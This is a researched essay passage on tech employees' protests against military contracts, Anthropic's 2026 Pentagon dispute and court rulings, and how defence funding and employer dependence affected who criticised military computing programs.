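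The employees and academics were therefore right that software for labelling video would become part of targeting. Their protest changed who supplied it. Google's departure left the project with a supplier whose leaders were openly enthusiastic about military work and whose staff had joined knowing the company did such work. It may also have delayed the project, but Maven's later growth makes a lasting delay unlikely.

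### Why other employees got less

In February 2019, a group of Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a $479 million contract, won the previous November, to adapt its HoloLens headset for the Army. The headset would show soldiers maps, night vision and aiming information. The employees objected that they had not agreed to develop weapons and that the headset would make killing feel like a video game. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied within days that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Two years later, the Army agreed to buy up to $21.9 billion worth of headsets over a decade.

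Problems with the headset itself damaged the program. Soldiers who tested it in 2022 reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and Congress then refused most of the money for the next batch. Anduril took over the program from Microsoft in 2025. The program's troubles, like those of DARPA's land vehicle in 1988, had little to do with the protesters.

Google's employees fared worse when they protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. Some employees had objected since 2021. On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the cloud business's chief executive, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 altogether, and it kept the contract. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive,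 told the staff that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

Microsoft employees had also protested against the company's work for Israel, and it had dismissed several of them. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft commissioned a new review. On 25 September Brad Smith, its president, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off certain storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

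| Protest | Contract | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | At least $15 million expected | Leave, and never build warfare technology | Google left and adopted a narrower rule |
| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | $479 million | Cancel | Contract kept, much larger one followed |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Cancel | Contract kept, about 50 dismissals |
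| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2025 | Not published | End all work for the Israeli military | Some services to one unit cut, several dismissals |

Money explains part of the pattern. Maven was a small pilot project for Google, and leaving it cost the company little revenue that year, although managers had hoped the work would bring in much more later. The job market had also changed. In 2018 companies were competing fiercely for AI engineers and could not risk upsetting them. By the time Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters in 2024, it had been cutting thousands of jobs for more than a year.

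Neither explanation works for Microsoft in 2025, when technology companies were still cutting jobs and the Israeli military was a valuable customer. The difference was that Microsoft's standard terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians, so Smith could present the cut-off as enforcing a contract without taking a position on the war. He could also keep the rest of the military's business. The protesters had spent more than a year asking for much more, but journalists supplied proof of a specific breach, and Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. The journalists had relied partly on sources inside Microsoft, so employees may have achieved more by passing on information than by occupying offices.

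Google may not have had this option with Nimbus. The Israeli finance ministry said in 2021 that the contract was written to prevent Google and Amazon from shutting down services under pressure from a boycott. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported, based on leaked documents, that the contract forbids the companies from restricting the government's access even if the government breaks their terms of service.

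The effect on surveillance was probably small. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the European data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, took the position that employees at other companies had argued for. Anthropic had been supplying American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed.

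In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit any lawful use. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

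Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly that the technology was not yet reliable enough. Models like Claude sometimes do things their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act without supervision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon that, judging by its training and tests, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also said publicly that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make the technology more reliable. Unlike Ornstein, Smith and Suchman, who had wanted to keep machines out of certain decisions permanently, Amodei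 wanted to keep his company's models out only until they were good enough.

Amodei's objection to surveillance would remain even if the technology improved. He argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would give Americans little protection, and a more capable Claude would make the problem worse. Anthropic also said that giving up its two limits would betray its values, so both were partly questions of principle for the company.

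The Pentagon could answer concerns about reliability by pointing out that it tests each model itself before approving it for use, and that its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests of the whole weapon. Officials could reasonably say that the buyer should decide whether a product is good enough, but a developer sees failures during training that a customer may never come across.

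### The objection to a private veto

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

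The case against private vetoes is partly democratic and partly practical. The America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would agree that a company's executives should not decide how a country fights. The practical concern is that a company's limits could interfere with an operation under way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor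 about Claude's part in the operation, and Michael said this made him doubt that the software would keep working when it was needed. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Both parts are good reasons to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted that and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. A supplier can veto an operation only if the customer has no alternative. In February 2026 the Pentagon had almost no alternative, because Claude was the only leading model on its classified networks.

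Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to stop. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he signed a formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

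### What rivals and their employees did

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two concerns and that the Pentagon had accepted them. OpenAI's published wording allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That is much weaker than Anthropic's limit, because the Pentagon writes its own policy and does not require a human to approve every attack. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, later reached agreements for classified networks.

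Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI took its side, signing an open letter that asked their companies to refuse the same two uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over OpenAI's agreement. In the California case, 38 people from leading AI companies told the court that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

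If all the leading companies had kept Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to drop the limits. Instead, the other companies' leaders signed agreements with the Pentagon, and their employees could do little about it. The companies did support Anthropic on a narrower point through their trade associations, which told the courts that any contractor might be treated the same way.

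### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The law before Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had dropped its initial claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon, and Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment's protection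 of speech. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and found no malice. Katsas considered malice irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).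 He also gave no weight to Anthropic's inability to alter an installed model, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

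Because the statutes differ, both courts could be right about the definition, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But Lin thought the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court thought it acted because the company refused a contract term. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, which was all the appeals court had to consider, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, military or not. In the memo behind the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which fits Lin's explanation better.

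### What the refusal changed

Anthropic lost some business, but much less than it might have. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers asked what the designation meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, before most of the damage could happen, and government lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. The September ruling still excludes the company from the Pentagon's supply chain.

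The Pentagon continued to use AI but moved to replace Anthropic as its supplier. It still used Claude through Maven during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Michael explained that he could not just switch to another model because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of 11 September, officials expected to have moved all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. On that schedule, replacing what had been the only leading model on those networks would take about seven months. Michael promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model. If he keeps that promise, the next company to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

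Anthropic's Pentagon terms had included its two limits for about two years, and officials had not treated them as a security risk. The clause permitting any lawful use has now replaced that arrangement, so Congress and the Pentagon decide the limits on military AI. In June, a Senate committee drafted a human-judgement requirement for autonomous weapons, which would write into law part of what Anthropic had sought by contract. Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute prompted the draft.

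The appeals court's decision may matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading any of them could be labeled a supply-chain risk.

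On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) described a supporting brief from a bipartisan group of 17 former officials. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In August, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

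## How did grants, contracts and prestige shape who spoke and who was heard?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because most of its money came from investors and commercial customers. Few American computer scientists had that independence in the 1980s. Professors needed outside grants to pay their students and buy equipment, and the biggest sponsor in their field was the Defense Department, whose programs some of them wanted to criticise.

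### The Pentagon's share, then and now

The Defense Department's 60 percent share of federal money for computer science research from 1976 to 1995 includes spending on companies and government laboratories. Universities received only 35 to 45 percent of the total, according to the National Research Council, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) mattered more to them. NSF usually supplied 40 to 45 percent of the money for basic research, except from 1983 to 1987, when Strategic Computing and SDI were getting started.

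Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned about the military's growing influence on academic computer science in Computers and People in 1986 and in *Military direction of academic CS research*, a viewpoint for Communications of the ACM. By his calculation, NSF's share of basic research funding in the field had dropped from 69 percent in 1976 to about 31 percent in 1985. When he included applied research, he concluded that military agencies now directed most academic work in the field. The National Research Council's later figures instead show NSF consistently providing about 40 percent of all university funding for computer science research. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reports that support from the four main federal agencies rose almost tenfold after 1976, to more than $500 million.

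The latest figures are for fiscal 2024. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D* puts the Defense Department's share at $3.4 billion of $6.7 billion. Its companion table, *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*, shows a much smaller share for the department at universities, $294 million of $1.4 billion.

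| Federal money for computer science research | Defense Department | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients, 1976–1995 | about 60% | about 20% |
| All recipients, fiscal 2024 | 51% | 14% |
| Universities only, fiscal 2024 | 20% | 60% |

A professor today is therefore much less likely to need the Pentagon than Thompson's colleagues were.

### How money can affect a debate without threats

People who think a program is foolish or wrong tend not to apply to it, so the researchers in it tend to support it more than their field does. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 specialists, 600 doubt a program and 400 believe in it. If 10 percent of the doubters and 40 percent of the believers apply for funding, the applicants will be 60 doubters and 160 believers. Believers will then make up 73 percent of the applicants, though they are only 40 percent of the field. No one has changed their mind or kept quiet,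 but an official who consults only the program's researchers will think that most experts support it.

Dependence can also silence people who already have doubts. Thompson wrote from experience that academics were reluctant to criticise Strategic Computing and SDI because "we're financially dependent on these major DoD initiatives", and criticism would hurt the field, at least in the short run. He described a fear that the whole field would lose money, rather than that officials would punish the critic. A researcher with that fear can keep quiet out of loyalty to colleagues.

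Others found the work interesting. According to Mohr, Parnas told SDIO that many researchers saw missile defence as a "pot of gold" for their projects and an exciting puzzle that was "fun to work on". In *Computers, Ethics, and Collective Violence*, Summers and Markusen (1992) list "technological curiosity" among the reasons well-meaning professionals contribute to destructive projects. Another is that each person does only a small part. Four engineering students with summer jobs at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory agreed that nobody could contribute enough in a few months to feel responsible for a new weapon. People also tell themselves that someone else would do the job if they refused, which was often true of SDI. Summers and Markusen drew their list from case studies and psychological theory, and did not measure how common these reasons were among computer scientists.

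### Exaggerated promises as somebody else's problem

Researchers had little to lose from Strategic Computing, since its money was new and threatened no existing grants. Roland and Shiman write that most were reluctant to scrutinize the program. Commentators in the computer press called the plan "remarkably ambitious" and its applications staggeringly difficult, but the two historians found that these commentators seemed to regard the exaggerated claims as DARPA's problem. The commentators worried more that the established centres would get all the money, and Cooper responded by promising open competition for contracts.

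The researchers had little reason to scrutinize the promises made to Congress. One who persuaded Congress that they were inflated would have helped taxpayers but cost his own colleagues funding. As Thompson explained the reasoning, the big military programs would almost certainly not deliver what Congress had been told to expect, but they would produce some knowledge and some funding, so it was rational for academics to support any of them. This reasoning ignored the risk to the field's reputation. By 1989 Schwartz had cut DARPA's spending on AI and robotics by about a third.

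None of this proves that money silenced any particular researcher, and many probably welcomed Strategic Computing because they believed in it. Restrictions on publishing are better documented. Thompson wrote that Strategic Computing was, as far as he knew, the first program to enforce clauses that made academics submit papers to their sponsor 30, 60 or even 90 days before publication. In 1981 DARPA had asked university chip designers to keep foreigners away from their research equipment. The California Institute of Technology agreed, but the faculty at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. Some researchers were more cautious than the rules required. One professor refused to let his student's dissertation go to a colleague of Thompson's in Czechoslovakia because sending it might offend his military sponsor, although it was marked for unlimited distribution.

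DARPA hired Roland and Shiman to write the history of Strategic Computing. Duke University, which employed them, wanted them to be free to report what they found, while DARPA's agents wanted the right to approve the manuscript. A new office director, Howard Frank, then decided that DARPA should not sponsor the book, because a favourable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. The funding stopped, and Duke and Roland covered the shortfall. The book was still published, but historians without a university's support might have had to accept DARPA's terms or give up.

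### Parnas's eighth essay

The last of the eight essays that Parnas sent with his resignation is about money, while the others are about software. Several people had told him they knew the SDI software could not be built but wanted the program to continue because it might fund some good research. Parnas thought this raised an obvious moral problem, since Congress was funding the program in the hope of getting a missile shield. But he said he was no expert on morals, and he spent most of the essay arguing that the research would not be very good.

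Parnas blamed the way the Pentagon chose projects. Its best researchers worked in laboratories, he said, and managers thought their best engineers too valuable to read proposals. That left decisions to officials who had often succeeded at neither research nor engineering and who relied on advice from people they knew. In nearly 20 years of Pentagon work, Parnas had seen contractors take approaches they considered unwise because their customers asked for them, and customers adopt positions they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in them. A bad idea could therefore survive for years without either side having a good reason to support it.

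He thought the SDIO panel he had just left was no better. None of its members had built real battle-management software, and it had no experts on calculating trajectories or recognising patterns. "All of its members stand to profit from continuation of the program," he wrote. He gave no figures, and standing to profit from a program does not prove that someone's support for it is insincere. The remaining members, who became the Eastport group, went on to criticise the designs of SDIO's contractors, which suggests they were not just trying to please their sponsor. But following the group's advice about battle management would have required SDIO to spend more on computer science.

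In his 1987 interview, Parnas said that scientists who knew the shield Reagan described was not real had told him, without embarrassment, "it is good for my laboratory". Old friends had written to him suggesting that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He named none of them, so nobody can check his account, but Thompson described very similar reasoning among his own colleagues.

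### A threat from the Pentagon's head of research

The clearest case of pressure came from Donald Hicks, a physicist from the aerospace company Northrop who became the Pentagon's head of research in 1985. At his confirmation hearing that July, he told senators he was reluctant to fund even basic research at places where someone vocally rejected the department's aims. He went further in an interview with *Science* the following April. He was mainly upset about computer scientists who depended on Pentagon funds but doubted that anyone could write SDI's software. "They're free to keep their mouths shut," he said, adding that he was free not to give them the money.

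*Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* (Goodwin, 1986) describes the reaction after Hicks, the R&D chief, objected to paying outspoken critics of the Pentagon. Senator Proxmire called for him to resign, and a White House official called him "a loose cannon". Sidney Drell, the president of the American Physical Society, found the suggestion of a loyalty test "chilling". In June Hicks wrote to Science that the Pentagon applied no political tests and wanted to encourage controversy, and that his objection was "a personal view". Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger defended his right to hold it. Hicks soon announced that he would leave, but he had also just lost a fight over a more powerful job, so his critics may not have driven him out.

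Goodwin names no researcher who lost a grant because of Hicks, and Hicks said there was no rule against funding critics. The threat may still have deterred some researchers from speaking out. Hicks also said he would probably not stand in the way if a critic's research was vital, so the people with the most to fear were those the Pentagon could easily replace. A well-known professor could speak out more safely than a graduate student looking for a job.

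Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out, but he kept them. His case shows that public criticism did not automatically end a career in defence research, but his years of work for the Navy made him unusually hard to replace.

### Who got a hearing

CPSR's founders had little to fear from Hicks, because their laboratory at Xerox did not depend on DARPA. Finn and DuPont point out that being white-collar professionals also protected the founders. Elsewhere in Silicon Valley, chip manufacturers fired workers who tried to organise unions, and members of another activist group who worked on defence contracts risked their security clearances. Finn and DuPont think it also helped that CPSR presented its activism as a moral choice rather than a dispute with employers.

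This independence let them speak, but it did not make officials or newspapers listen. CPSR's leaders and Jacky had published warnings about military software before Parnas resigned, but it was his resignation that put the subject on the front page of the New York Times. The historian Rebecca Slayton, in R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, connects this to the rising status of computer scientists in the Defense Department, which had begun to include more of them on its expert panels. Unlike CPSR's founders, Parnas had a position to resign from, though he was less independent than they were because he still earned money from the Navy.

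His record also protected him from the easiest reply to a critic, the accusation of playing politics. *The Politics of Some Scientists*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, dismissed the scientific case against SDI as a "pseudo-scientific barrage". That charge was hard to make against a longtime Navy consultant. But McCarthy's attack on SDI's critics in *Computing for SDI* made no exception for him.

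Credentials only partly explain who got a hearing. Parnas also drew attention because he resigned, which is more newsworthy than publishing an article, and because his essays were more thorough than anything the public had seen on the subject. Brooks and Everett were at least as eminent, but they wrote privately to a chairman, and hardly anybody noticed.

It also matters whether a critic's colleagues agree with him. Slayton writes in *Speaking as scientists* that physicists reached a measure of consensus about SDI because they could argue from natural laws, while computing professionals remained divided between theory and practice. An official who disliked what Parnas said could therefore quote Cohen or Seitz, who were just as well qualified. No comparable group of physicists contradicted the American Physical Society's study of beam weapons.

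### Staying inside or leaving

Many researchers with doubts about a military program stay in it because they think they can do more good there. Parnas's career offers some support for that belief. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review the design of a new computer, which he found "incredibly inept". He joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory who wanted to stop the project. The contractors and civil servants who hoped to build careers on it resisted, and convincing the senior officers took several years, but the Navy abandoned it. An outsider would probably never have seen the design. Parnas also agreed with Einstein that in some circumstances a refusal to work on weapons might "put the world in the hands of its worst enemies", and he did not rule out working on them again.

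Insiders can also change a design. Pentagon reviewers who objected to SDI's satellite "garages" got them replaced without having to persuade Congress or the newspapers.

But people who stay usually cannot voice their doubts publicly. When Cooper quarrelled with Senators Tsongas and Biden about missile defence, he privately shared their distrust of the program, and his superior, DeLauer, opposed it too. According to Roland and Shiman, both men thought it could not work and feared it would take money from better projects. Cooper's public loyalty gave him no power to restrain SDI, because the White House had noticed the resistance inside the Pentagon and gave the program its own office.

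The economist Albert Hirschman examined this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that a complaint from inside an organisation carries more weight if the person might really leave. Officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War tended to stay, often because they thought they could prevent something worse. Their colleagues came to see them as the resident doubters and could predict and discount what they said.

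Parnas avoided this by staying in military work long enough to gain knowledge and a reputation, and then leaving publicly. He could do that only once, and it meant giving up his place on the panel. If he had stayed, the Eastport report might have included a forceful dissent, though perhaps only in an appendix, like the letters from Brooks and Everett.

### What AI researchers think about military work

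Self-selection and silence make it hard to tell from public debate how many researchers object to military work. Surveys partly solve this problem. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In autumn 2019 they received 524 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. About 58 percent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer objected to work on military surveillance tools, and fewest to work on logistics software. Michael Horowitz, one of Zhang's co-authors, later oversaw the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

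Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals in American industry how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Its 2020 report draws on 160 replies. Nearly four in five respondents were positive or neutral, and willingness rose if the project had a humanitarian purpose. Much like the researchers who found SDI fun to work on, respondents liked the interesting problems and unusual resources. Discomfort with how the Pentagon would use their work discouraged them most.

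RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published a larger comparison in 2022. It surveyed software engineers who worked at three big Silicon Valley companies, worked at defence contractors or had graduated from leading computer science departments. Most were comfortable with a range of military uses of AI, but almost a third of those at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

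Most respondents seem to have judged military work by its use rather than by whether the Pentagon sponsored it, which would explain why these results look contradictory. Physicists made a similar distinction in 1986, when they supported research on missile defence but opposed deploying it. The survey figures are less certain, because CSET's 160 respondents are too few to represent the industry and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer any of the surveys. Expressing an objection is also easier than acting on it, and very few of the Google employees who signed the letter against Project Maven later resigned.

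### When the researchers work for companies

Industry now pays for roughly three-quarters of American research and development, and the federal government for less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. Companies build the leading AI models, so the Pentagon has to attract them as a customer. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative use. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million.

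These contracts were smaller at first than their ceilings suggest. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. Even if it had spent up to the ceiling within a year, the money would have been about 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI was then reporting. A company of that size did not need the money the way a university laboratory needed DARPA funding in 1985.

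The contracts also gave the companies a reputation for handling serious government work, which could bring in much larger sales. On the day of its award, xAI announced a version of its Grok model for government and said that every federal agency could buy it. SDIO had once hoped to gain prestige from its association with universities, but now the armed forces were giving prestige to companies. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer.

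The government can still punish a company that refuses. Hicks threatened only to withhold a researcher's grant, while Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

The sponsor with the most power over individual researchers is now usually their employer. Much of their pay comes as shares, which can be worth far more than their salary. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he distrusted the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, though he said the shares were about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the condition after the report. The agreement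 would also have covered criticism of a Pentagon contract, although the dispute was not about military work.

Professors have become less dependent on the Pentagon, but those who avoid its grants may still depend on technology companies that sell to it. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI ethics researchers at four leading universities for a 2021 paper. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology firms.
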